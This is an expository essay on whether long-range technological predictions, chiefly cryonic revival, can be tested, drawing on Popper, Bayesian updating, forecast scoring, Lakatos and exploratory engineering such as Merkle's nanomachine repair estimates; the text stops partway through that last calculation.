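# Can Predictions About Far-Future Technology Be Tested? Cryonic Revival and Other Long-Range Forecasts

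## Revival as a test case, and what it means to check a prediction

Cryonics is the practice of storing a legally dead person, or only their brain, at very low temperature in the hope of revival. Revival means restoring that person to conscious life with their memories and personality. Supporters imagine doing this either by biologically repairing the preserved tissue or by whole brain emulation, a computer model of that person's brain detailed enough to reproduce what it does. Neither technology exists. The company Tomorrow.bio offers preservation "in a state in which future medical technology might be able to revive you".

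The idea dates from the 1960s, when Robert Ettinger published the book that started the movement. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, he pictured "huge surgeon-machines, working 24 hours a day for decades or even centuries". The practice has stayed small. The Cryonics Institute (2024) in Michigan reported that it had 264 human "patients", as the movement calls the people it stores, that December. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* gives a count of 252 for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Arizona. Nobody has revived any of them, and supporters do not expect it soon. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics*, Merkle (1992) wrote of carrying patients to the medicine of the late 21st or 22nd century. Anyone deciding today whether to believe the prediction therefore has to judge it by something other than its outcome.

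### What happens after legal death

*Biostasis*, a research roadmap by McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), describes the usual sequence. The patient's heart stops and a health professional pronounces legal death. McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that lets a cryonics team start earlier. In the best case, a team waiting nearby then restores some circulation with chest compressions or a pump and gives drugs, including anticoagulants such as heparin to prevent clotting. Technicians next pump a protective solution through the blood vessels and cool the body or head, usually for storage in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The solution needs open vessels, and after hours without circulation it may not get through. Cryonics organizations often go ahead anyway, because they are reluctant to judge how much damage erases a person.

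The solution is meant to prevent ice. In plain freezing, ice forms first outside the cells and draws water out of them. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, add that ice can tear cell membranes, letting their contents leak, and can change the shape of proteins. In vitrification, chemicals called cryoprotectants, which work something like antifreeze, replace enough of the water that the tissue cools into a glass and no ice forms. A glass holds its molecules in place about as well as ice does, without the crystals. However, the chemicals are toxic at the concentrations needed, and large organs can crack because their parts cool at different rates, as Cryonics Research's *About Cryonics* notes. Laboratories routinely vitrify and rewarm egg cells and corneas, but whole organs remain difficult.

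In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians perfuse the brain with a fixative such as glutaraldehyde, which chemically bonds proteins together, before they add cryoprotectant and vitrify the brain. Fixation preserves fine structure very well, but it also ends biological function, and undoing the bonds is far beyond present technology. A person who hopes to wake up in a repaired body therefore has reason to prefer vitrification alone, while someone who expects emulation may care only about the structure.

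A brain may still hold a person's memories and personality after its activity stops. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point to surgery in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases. Long-term memory and personality come through largely intact, which suggests that both depend on durable structure. If so, the main concern is the destruction of that structure. Short-term memory probably does not depend on it, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt that current methods can save it.

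Cryonicists call the point of no return information-theoretic death. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle says it occurs when the structures that encode memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". As a comparison, he describes a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window and stops working at once, though its data may still be on the disk. Cremation, by contrast, destroys the information, since nobody could infer the brain's structure from stirred ashes. Legal death is different again, since a court may declare a sailor dead while he is alive on an island.

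The words "in principle" extend this definition to every possible future technology. A doctor can check whether a heart has stopped, but no one can measure whether all those technologies would fail. Merkle accepts that any judgment that they would fail rests on theory about the limits of technology, and would have to change if the theory did. Survival may also come in degrees, with some memories recoverable and others gone.

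### Three claims inside one

"Revival will work" runs together at least three claims:

- The information claim: the preserved brain still holds enough structure for somebody to infer the person's memories and personality.
- The physics claim: a technology that could use that structure, to repair the brain or to emulate it, is physically possible.
- The delivery claim: somebody will build that technology and use it on the stored person by a given date.

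The information claim is that the preserved brain holds what revival would need. This is a claim about the present, and no later invention will change whether it is true, but it is still not easy to check. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues concede that neuroscientists do not yet know exactly which structures carry memory, and that nobody has published a procedure that reliably preserves the whole map of connections in a human brain. For this reason they call today's methods "experimental". They reserve "verifiable" for procedures that demonstrably preserve a person's psychology, and none exists.

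The physics claim is also about the present, although it sounds like a prediction. If the laws of nature permit a brain-repairing machine in 2300, they permit one now, so people can already examine the question.

The remaining claim, about delivery, can't be tested yet. It also includes assumptions that are not scientific. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has a cryonics contract, separates the laboratory evidence from "hazier assumptions about the future" on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, such as that the storage companies stay in business and that later generations want to wake anyone up. Ettinger's hopes failed for this kind of reason. The worldwide freezer programs he hoped for in the 1970s never appeared, though no law of physics ruled them out. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, calls preserving a brain's microscopic structure a major technological challenge and expects the later stages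 to be harder still.

People easily confuse the claim that preservation keeps enough information with the claim that revival will work. Tomorrow.bio's home page says physicians see a relevant chance that "future revival" will work, and links to a survey of 334 US doctors. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports a median answer of 25.5%, but for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information. The chance that a given customer wakes up must be lower, since it also depends on the technology, the storage company and a good preservation.

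### Forms of prediction

Predictions also differ in form, which determines when anyone can check them. In cardiac arrest, a brain at normal body temperature usually survives four to six minutes without blood flow. According to Cryonics Archive's *Scientists’ Cryonics FAQ*, experimenters have revived dogs after 16 minutes with no neurological damage, and hospitals will "someday" extend human survival in the same way. The prediction about hospitals is a possibility claim, meaning that something can be done at some time, with no date attached. "By 2040, hospitals will routinely save patients after 16 minutes" is a dated forecast, and adding a probability would improve it. "If the dog protocol succeeds in a human trial, hospitals will adopt it within ten years" is a conditional forecast.

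Anyone can check in 2041 whether the dated forecast was right. The time until then is its forecast horizon. The conditional forecast can be judged only if the trial takes place and succeeds; otherwise it lapses, neither right nor wrong. The possibility claim could be proved true on any day, but no amount of waiting can prove it false. This counts against the claim under the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which requires a scientific statement to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

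Predictions of revival take all of these forms. Most are possibility claims, as in *Spending eternity in liquid nitrogen*, a 2012 news report in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, where cryonicists admit that they do not know how far off revival might be. The *Scientists' Cryonics FAQ* makes a conditional claim, that technology able to manipulate matter with atomic precision would be enough to reverse cryonics if someone develops it and enough information survives. Few predictions give a date. One that does, and comes due in four years, is from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary. He renamed himself FM-2030, partly for his hundredth birthday and partly, according to the skeptic Michael Shermer in *Nano Nonsense & Cryonics* (2001), for the year in which nanotechnology would make cryonics succeed. He died of cancer in 2000, and Alcor stores his head.

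### Probability, evidence and scores

Sandberg puts the chance that cryonics works at "maybe 10%". This is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because there are no past revivals to count. It can be read as a bet, in which case he should think odds of 9 to 1 against are fair.

Evidence moves a degree of belief by way of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

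new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose somebody assigns a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that preserved brains keep their information. A laboratory then reports a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A result that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however striking it looks.

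This helps with one of the most common arguments against cryonics. In *The fantasy of cryonics in an unexpected place* on Respectful Insolence, the surgeon David Gorski asks why anyone should expect to revive a dead human when nobody can freeze a living mammal in liquid nitrogen and bring it back. The essay *When Science Can’t Help* replies that we shouldn't expect today's technology to do this, even if future technology could. Some invented numbers show how much the lack of a revived mammal should lower belief in revival. The chance of seeing no revived mammal by now might be 98% if revival is eventually possible, and it is 100% if revival is impossible. The ratio is 0.98, which lowers a belief of 10% to 9.8%. The same evidence counts more against the forecast that someone will revive a human by 2030. If that were on course, a revived mouse or pig would probably exist already, so the chance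 of seeing none might be 20%. The ratio is then about 0.2, which lowers a belief of 10% to roughly 2%.

So Gorski's observation is strong evidence against early revival but very weak evidence against eventual revival. This reply also limits the evidence defenders can use, however. To the extent that we would expect to see the same things today whether or not revival will eventually happen, what we see today can't support the claim that it will.

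Likelihood ratios apply before the outcome is known, while calibration and the Brier score are used afterwards to grade the forecaster. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster says 70% on twenty occasions, about fourteen of the events should happen; if only eight do, the forecaster was overconfident. A forecaster can be well calibrated but useless, for instance by always giving the base rate (how often the event has happened in comparable cases), regardless of the details of the case.

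The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Somebody who says 90% ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09. If they are right only six times, they average 0.33, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

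Because the score squares the error, forecasters can expect the best score when they report their honest estimate. If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q.

Neither tool is much use for a single event. Suppose nobody has been revived by the end of 2100. A person who gave revival a 10% chance scores 0.01 and a person who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, but those scores wouldn't show who understood the matter better. Scoring needs many forecasts that have already come due, so the track record here has to come from other technologies.

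### Faith or hypothesis

Critics of cryonics often say that evidence can't test it. Shermer calls it "too much like religion", based almost entirely on faith in the future. Gorski says that its advocates appeal to magic in the form of nanobots. The Society for Cryobiology, the professional body for research on life at low temperatures, called storing a body in the hope of revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science" in a 2018 statement, which is reproduced in Cryonics Archive's *Cold War*.

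Defenders answer that cryonics is a technological proposition and that people can examine its parts with known science, much as engineers worked out that spaceflight was feasible decades before anyone reached space. Paul Crowley, who blogs as ciphergoth (2010), writes in *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics* that cryonics would be refuted if a better understanding of memory proved that freezing inevitably causes information-theoretic death. Merkle goes further and calls cryonics a literal experiment. In his letter in Cryonics Archive's *Cryonics and Scientific American*, he says it will have succeeded if medicine some decades from now restores the people at Alcor to health.

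Much of this quarrel arises because the two sides are arguing about different claims. Shermer's best-known argument is that a thawed strawberry turns to mush, and that the same happens to a brain. That is an empirical objection to the information claim, and it makes sense only if evidence can count against the claim. Merkle's reply, that vitrification forms almost no ice, is empirical too. The charge of faith fits the delivery claim much better, because defenders usually give no date for it. Shermer says that success is "not impossible", only exceptionally unlikely, and Gorski grants that cryonics breaks no well-accepted law of physics. Calling success improbable is different from saying that nothing could refute the idea.

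The defenders' position is also hard to disprove. Crowley's decisive finding would have to show that no technology could ever infer the brain's original structure, and McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues argue that future imaging may recover detail that looks lost under today's microscopes. They rightly want researchers to test such methods soon, but until somebody does, a defender can answer almost any picture of a damaged brain by saying that a better microscope might recover the missing detail. Some cryonicists hold that nobody should ever be presumed dead unless their brain has been completely destroyed. The *Scientists' Cryonics FAQ*, written to defend the practice, concedes that cryonics in this form is "hard to falsify" and calls the view "normative rather than scientific".

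## Whether a claim with no deadline can be proved wrong

The prediction of revival is hard to falsify mainly because of its form, which has little to do with cryonics in particular. Popper distinguished universal statements, such as "all ravens are black", from purely existential statements, such as "there are white ravens". A single white raven would refute the universal statement, but no observation can refute the existential one, because people who have found only black ravens have not looked everywhere, and a white one may hatch next year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns to make the same point, since failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

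Finding one white raven would prove that white ravens exist and refute the claim that there are none. Searchers can't prove that there are none, however, so they can't refute the claim that white ravens exist. Popper counted the refutable kind of statement as science because laws of nature have that form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and that one working machine would overturn it.

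### The verse that summons the Devil

Critics told Popper that it was perverse to exclude existential statements from science. A reader quotes his answer, from *Conjectures and Refutations*, in Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019). Popper imagines a theory that there is a series of Latin couplets that immediately makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right manner at the right time and place. He describes the Devil as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof", so that witnesses could recognise him. One successful recital would prove the theory, but a failed one would not disprove it, because the reciter may have used the wrong verse, pronunciation or time.

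Some of Popper's positivist friends, who counted any verifiable statement as scientific, told him that this theory was scientific but false. Popper agreed that it was false, but asked how they could know, since no observation could refute it. Their position was even weaker on one theory of probability. In a large enough universe, nearly everything that can happen will happen somewhere, so the statement about the verse is almost certainly true, and no evidence could make it less likely. Popper preferred to call the statement metaphysical, which left him free to reject it on grounds other than observation. He thought metaphysical statements could be meaningful and could later become part of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Copernicus's sun-centered universe, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it, though later astronomers found ways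 to test it.

"Revival will someday be possible" has the same form as the theory about the verse. It means that some method, used on some date, would revive a preserved person. One revival would prove it, but a failed attempt would show only that one method did not work on one day. The argument from a large universe also applies. Somebody, somewhere, may revive a frozen brain, so the statement could be true even if nobody stored in Arizona is ever revived.

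The claim that no revival method will ever work is a universal statement, so a single revival would refute it. By Popper's test, this makes the critic's claim scientific, unlike the supporter's claim that some method will eventually work. But Popper gave a theory credit only for surviving tests that it might well have failed, and the critic's claim hasn't been tested this way because nobody has yet built a revival method to try.

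Even if a patient woke up, people would have to judge whether they were the stored person with their own memories or someone who had learned about that life from the records. Popper held that scientists accept a report of an observation by agreement, much as a jury agrees on a verdict, and that they can reconsider it later.

### What a date or a mechanism changes

Adding a date makes the claim refutable only if the claim is about an observable event. If the claim is "Revival will be possible by 2100," a supporter could still say in 2101 that revival had been possible but nobody had chosen to build the machine it required. To be checkable, the claim has to be that somebody will have revived a preserved person by then.

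A supporter might also say that future doctors will eventually revive every well-preserved patient. One revival would not prove this, because other patients would still be waiting, and a long wait would not refute it, because they might be revived later. Popper noticed this problem in statements of the form "for every x there is a y", which can't be refuted by waiting if there is no limit on how late the y may come. Only the loss of a patient, for instance in a thaw, would show that the claim was false. Customers care about something close to this claim, since they want to know whether they will be revived, not just whether someone will.

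A claim with no deadline is easier to test if it names a mechanism. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic table implied that such an element existed, but chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. The claim that the element existed had then become part of a theory with other testable consequences. A claim about revival also becomes easier to test when it says how revival would work. Suppose somebody predicts that machines will read the connections between neurons from vitrified tissue and then rebuild them. That prediction fails if vitrification destroys the connections, which researchers can investigate now, or if the machines are physically impossible. Refuting it would rule out only this mechanism, though, and a supporter could still claim that some other method will work.

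### Why probabilities escape refutation too

Careful supporters give a probability, as Sandberg does with his 10%. Observation can't strictly refute a probability either. In Popper's example, somebody says that a coin is fair, and it then lands heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million sets of twenty tosses, so in practice everybody would drop the claim. But the result does not contradict it, because anyone who tosses a fair coin for long enough should expect such a run.

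Popper addressed this problem with a rule of method, under which physicists treat extremely improbable results as ruled out and abandon a probability estimate when they can reproduce a departure from it at will. The rule works for gases and coins because experimenters can repeat the trial. Cryonic revival by 2100 will either happen or not, and nobody can repeat the trial, so neither outcome would refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance.

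Bayesians therefore replace refutation with the likelihood ratio, which measures how much an observation should shift belief in a claim, even when the observation doesn't contradict it. The absence of a revival so far is then evidence against the claim, and the more probable a revival would have been by now if the claim were true, the stronger that evidence is.

### How much silence should count

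Suppose that somebody today gives a 20% probability to the claim that revival of the people now in storage will ever work. Let c be the chance that, if revival ever works, it will have happened by 2100. If the claim is false, there will certainly be no revival by 2100. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing none is 1 − c. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − c, and after a century with no revival:

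new odds = prior odds × (1 − c)

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If c is 30%, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is a probability of about 15%. If c is 90%, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is a probability of about 2%.

| Chance of revival by 2100, if revival ever works | Belief that it ever works, after no revival by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
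| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

The bottom row matches Popper's refutation, because the supporter was certain that revival would come by 2100 if it came at all. In the top row, the supporter expected nothing by 2100, so the absence of revival by then is no evidence against the claim. Two people can therefore rightly draw different conclusions from the same absence if they made different predictions beforehand. Popper also insisted that people agree in advance which observations would count against a theory.

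A supporter can't keep c at zero for every period. If revival ever works, it works on some date, so the chances for all the dates must add up to 100%. But the supporter can spread them thinly. Suppose that in 2100 they give the next period 30% of the remaining chance again, and do the same for each period after that. Belief falls to 11% after the second period without a revival and drops below 1% only after the ninth. If they put nearly all the chance after the year 3000, a lack of revivals this century would barely weaken the claim, but then they should tell customers that the storage has to last for a thousand years.

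Popper would not have accepted this use of probability. He thought science should prefer claims with more content, which are less probable because they can be wrong in more ways. "Someone will revive a vitrified brain with molecular machines before 2100" is less probable than "revival will someday be possible", but it is far more informative. His view is a fair warning against judging claims by their probability alone, because a supporter who replaces the detailed claim with the vague one makes it easier to believe by removing most of its content.

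### An excuse that anyone can use

In *When Science Can't Help*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares cases in which evidence is missing. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would be reporting amazing recoveries and some scientist would have run a controlled study, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence against it. Gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against evolution, because animals rarely fossilize. Yudkowsky thinks the lack of a revived mammal is similarly weak evidence against cryonics. In his view, the scientific verdict on cryonics is "not proven", and people who read this as a rejection are adding their own inference. He also repeats an analogy in which waiting for cryonicists to revive someone before signing up is like refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital.

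The ambulance comparison is circular. People get into ambulances because they know that the hospital exists and that ambulances usually arrive, whereas cryonics has no past revivals from which to estimate a success rate.

A broader objection is that anyone can use Yudkowsky's excuse. A believer in the Devil's verse could say that today's Latinists are not good enough to find it, and the promoter of any failed invention could say that the necessary parts are still to come. One commenter on the essay wondered whether Yudkowsky was playing down the scientific method because mainstream science did not support what he wanted to believe.

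The objection is right that the excuse does little to support the claim, since it gives nobody a reason to start at 20% rather than 0.02%. But the excuses for revival and for the verse differ, because people know independently of cryonics that nobody can yet repair tissue molecule by molecule, while the believer in the verse knows only that no verse has worked. Another reader of the essay asked whether preservation keeps the strengths of the connections between neurons as well as the connections themselves. Laboratories can look for evidence of that now, and if they looked and found none, that would count against it.

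### Who has to prove what

Merkle writes that anyone who wants to deprive terminally ill people of cryopreservation must at least prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it does not work, because the dying deserve no less than accused murderers do. He calls the opponents "cryonics deniers" and complains that they offer no evidence, let alone proof.

Opponents can't meet this demand by observation, because they would have to try every method at every future date. Observation can't rule out the Devil's verse either, yet nobody concludes from this that the verse exists. The usual reply is that the burden of proof falls on whoever says that a method exists, partly because they have the easier task, since a single success would settle the matter. Opponents could satisfy Merkle only with a general argument, for instance that preservation erases the information or that the laws of physics forbid the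 repair.

His comparison with a criminal trial better suits the question of whether the law should let people choose cryopreservation. Courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution, even when the accused is probably guilty, because a wrongful conviction does great harm. Similarly, someone could think revival very unlikely and still hold that the state needs a strong reason to stop a dying adult from choosing cryopreservation. This argument supports allowing the choice, but it doesn't make revival more probable, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the accused is innocent.

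Merkle describes cryonics as a clinical trial in which researchers would preserve some people, wait a hundred years and see whether the medicine of 2125 can revive them. People who choose burial or cremation are in effect the control group. He expects direct experimental proof, at some point, that future doctors either can or cannot revive today's patients. The trial could prove that they can, but never that they cannot, because Merkle also says that doctors who are unable to restore a patient to full health will keep the patient in liquid nitrogen until better technology arrives.

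### When moving a deadline is reasonable

If 2125 came and nobody had revived anyone, supporters would probably name a later date. This need not be dishonest. In the 19th century astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, and each supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus and calculated where it must be. In 1846 Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune in the calculated position. Popper approved, because the new assumption had allowed a new test of the theory.

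Popper's contrasting example was Marxism. In his account, Marxists predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, starting in the most developed economies. When revolutions came in less developed countries instead, they explained the failure away. They might blame counter-revolutionaries, without making a new prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers dispute this account of Marx, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

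The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had not found Neptune. Astronomers would surely have kept Newton's theory and blamed something else, such as the earth's atmosphere or asteroids hiding the planet. Lakatos concluded that scientists normally protect a central theory with a "protective belt" of other assumptions, so one failed prediction rarely brings it down. He therefore judged whole research programmes, each made up of a central theory and the changes its supporters make around it over time. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* distinguishes "progressive and degenerating problemshifts". *A Model of Science* explains that an adjustment should offer new, testable predictions, not merely fit existing data. *Imre Lakatos*, a set of teaching notes, adds that observation must then confirm some of those predictions.

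Suppose 2030, FM-2030's date for the success of cryonics, passes without a revival. A supporter might say that one particular problem has held up molecular repair, and that once researchers solve it, they should be able to repair a single vitrified cell within ten years. This would be a reasonable postponement because the new prediction could fail, whereas saying only that 2030 was too early would be evasion.

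By this standard cryonics has a mixed record. The change from plain freezing to vitrification answered an objection about ice damage, and it came with a prediction that laboratories could test, that tissue could be cooled without forming ice. Supporters have offered far fewer testable predictions about when revival will happen, mostly because they rarely give a date.

A postponement should also lower the forecaster's confidence. A forecaster might give revival a 20% chance of ever working, and a 90% chance of happening by 2100 if it ever works. If 2100 ends without a revival, the 20% should fall to about 2%. A forecaster who then announces a new deadline and still says 20% has ignored the evidence.

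According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, Paul Feyerabend called Lakatos's standard "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to abandon a degenerating programme. This seriously limits its use for testing claims about cryonic revival, since research could stall for a century and then recover when somebody invents a new tool. We can use the standard to identify evasion, but not to set a deadline.

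### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper also had an argument against giving a date at all. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future, as he thought Marxists were trying to do. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay critical of long-range forecasting, quotes this argument at length.

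Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could work out today the content of a discovery due in 2080 would already have made it. Popper also gave a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results, and he credited the technique to a communication from the mathematician Alan Turing.

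Nobody can now fully describe how doctors will revive a vitrified person, because anyone who could would already have the method. Any predicted date for revival is also uncertain, because it depends on several discoveries that haven't been made. Popper pointed out that astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike human society.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but this doesn't show that there will be any such things. The article imagines a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any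 such questions. The objection seems logically correct, but it is little help to forecasters because the article also accepts that people will probably discover a great deal that nobody anticipates.

A more useful reply is that people can foresee a capacity without foreseeing the discoveries behind it. The article mentions that some people predicted television at the beginning of the 20th century without knowing how to make a television set. Similarly, a person about to toss a coin can't know how it will land, but knows that they will find out in a minute and can put odds on the result. Popper's argument allows for this. He said that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The television example shows that such foresight sometimes succeeds, but not how often, since people remember the predictions that came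 true.

Max Daniel, a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the example of climate change. The state of the world in 2100 will depend on technologies that nobody can foresee in Popper's sense, yet it still makes sense to plan for a warmer climate. Daniel thought that forecasts about advanced AI were more difficult but not different in kind. The essay that quotes Popper argues that they are different in kind, because climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts extend trends, which can stop. But climate forecasts also depend on economic trends and political choices, which affect future emissions. The physical laws support a conditional forecast, that a given amount of emissions will produce roughly a given amount of warming.

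Sandberg's 2021 talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, *Popper vs macrohistory*, discussed where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and in what sense people can study long-range futures in a falsifiable way. *An Apologia for Theoretical History* suggests looking for stable groups of local or middle-range laws instead of one universal law of history. These laws might support forecasts about rates, such as how quickly the cost of a technology falls. Popper's warning still applies, since a trend may reverse when the conditions that produced it change. A forecaster who relies on a rate should therefore say which conditions have to continue.

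Predictions about what physical laws forbid are safer than predictions about how fast technology will advance. If the law of conservation of energy is true, no discovery in the year 3000 will produce a perpetual motion machine, and people can say so now without knowing anything else about the science of that time. Critics who say that no future method of revival will ever work are also making a prediction about knowledge that does not exist yet. To support it, they need either evidence that preservation has already destroyed the information revival requires or a physical law that rules out every future method.

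## Arguments from physics that a technology is possible

Gorski concedes that cryonics breaks no well-accepted law of physics, but this is weak support by itself, since perhaps nobody has worked out in enough detail what revival would require. Some supporters have therefore tried to use known physics to design machines that could repair a frozen brain. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea of building things molecule by molecule, calls this exploratory engineering.

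### Designing a machine that nobody can build yet

Exploratory engineers choose a task beyond present technology and design a machine for it on paper, using only well-established physics. Where they are unsure of a number, such as the strength of a part or the speed of a reaction, they assume an unfavorable value. If the machine still works on paper, they conclude that future engineers will be able to do at least this well. Those engineers would probably find a better design, but they could use this one if they didn't.

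Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler comparing exploratory engineering with conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary engineering. He says an ordinary engineer wants something a factory can make at a reasonable price, while an exploratory engineer wants something simple enough to analyze, even if it is wasteful.

In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will do, so he is not offering it as a way to predict events. In a seminar abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, he wrote that such methods can answer "a limited but illuminating range of questions".

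Nobody can build a prototype, so the argument has to rely on wide design margins instead of tests. These margins allow for errors in the numbers, but not for effects the designer left out. For example, a bridge designed to carry ten times its expected load can still fail in the wind if its designer didn't account for the vibrations wind can cause.

### The rocket equation

The standard example of success is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published a study of space travel by rocket in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backward, and conservation of momentum determines how much speed it gains from each kilogram it throws. Over the whole burn this adds up to

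speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 3 km/s, so the logarithm has to be about 3.1, and the rocket must weigh 23 times as much at launch as it does when the fuel runs out. That leaves about 4% of the launch mass for tanks, engines and cargo. With liquid hydrogen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, the exhaust speed is about 4.4 km/s and the ratio falls to 8.5. A rocket can also drop empty tanks on the way. If two kerosene stages share the work equally, each needs a ratio of only 4.8.

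Chemical fuel was good enough for spaceflight, and anyone could have checked this in 1903. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. According to Drexler, people in the early 20th century already understood the physics of rocket propulsion but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking needed to build large aerospace vehicles.

We can't infer from Tsiolkovsky's success, or from the early predictions of television, how often such reasoning works. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the federal nanotechnology program, puts him in the same tradition as recent studies of space elevators. The elevator designs need carbon nanotube materials that are still hypothetical, and nobody has built a space elevator. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which discusses Drexler's main technical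 book, adds the example of Babbage and Lovelace, who worked out some of the theory of computers decades before a working one existed.

A sound design can also go unbuilt. In 1980 NASA studied a factory on the Moon that would copy itself using conventional technology, and estimated that developing it would take 20 years and many billions of dollars. Nobody has funded the project, so the fact that the factory hasn't been built doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

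### Merkle's calculation

In *The technical feasibility of cryonics*, Merkle asks whether known chemistry and physics allow frozen tissue to be repaired. His longer version in the magazine *Cryonics* (1994) includes the calculations. He was writing about brains that contained ice. Alcor was then using concentrated glycerol, which he estimated should keep more than 60% of the brain's liquid from freezing if it reached the tissue.

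Merkle starts from the premise that a brain is an arrangement of atoms, and that "the atoms in a frozen brain are in the wrong places". Repair then means finding where each molecule is, working out where it belongs and moving it there. This depends on the frozen brain still containing enough information to work out the original arrangement. Merkle accepts that it does on biological rather than physical grounds, because long-term memories last for decades in living tissue and each bit of memory probably involves tens of thousands of molecules.

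The machines must locate the molecules in a brain that weighs about 1,400 grams. Most of that weight is water, which Merkle treats in bulk. The rest includes about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes. Merkle allows 100 bits to describe each atom and ten atoms of computer memory to store each bit. At this rate, a record of every atom in the brain would fill somewhat more than a cubic meter. Recording whole molecules would take much less memory, at 80 bits or fewer for each one, or about 10²⁵ bits in total.

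For his repair machines, Merkle borrows Drexler's proposed assembler, a robot with arms about 100 nanometers long that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. He estimates that a repair machine would weigh between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ atomic mass units, which is far heavier than a ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in living cells, but lighter than a bacterium.

**The time.** A ribosome takes about 10 seconds to build a protein of 400 units. Merkle gives his machines ten times as long, 100 seconds, to analyze, repair and move each protein. A typical lipid weighs a hundredth as much as a protein, so he allows it one second. The total is

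(1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds

If the job is allowed to take 10⁸ seconds, about three years, it needs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines, which would weigh 5 to 53 grams in total. Merkle says even 530 kilograms of machines would make little practical difference, because they could work outside the skull.

In this version, the equipment would use eight sizes of mechanical arm, up to a meter long, to fracture the cold brain into smaller and smaller pieces. The smallest machines would record and remove every molecule. A computer would work out their healthy arrangement, and the machines would rebuild the brain. Merkle suggests rebuilding it cold and adding cryoprotectants and strengthening proteins so it could survive warming.

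Merkle allows 10¹⁵ joules of energy for computing, enough for 10³⁷ logic operations at 10⁻²² joules each. He compares this to ten trillion human brains working for three years. He expects the energy to cost less than $10,000, because future solar cells should be so cheap that the main expense is renting desert land. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price he gives for electricity when he was writing, it would cost about $28 million.

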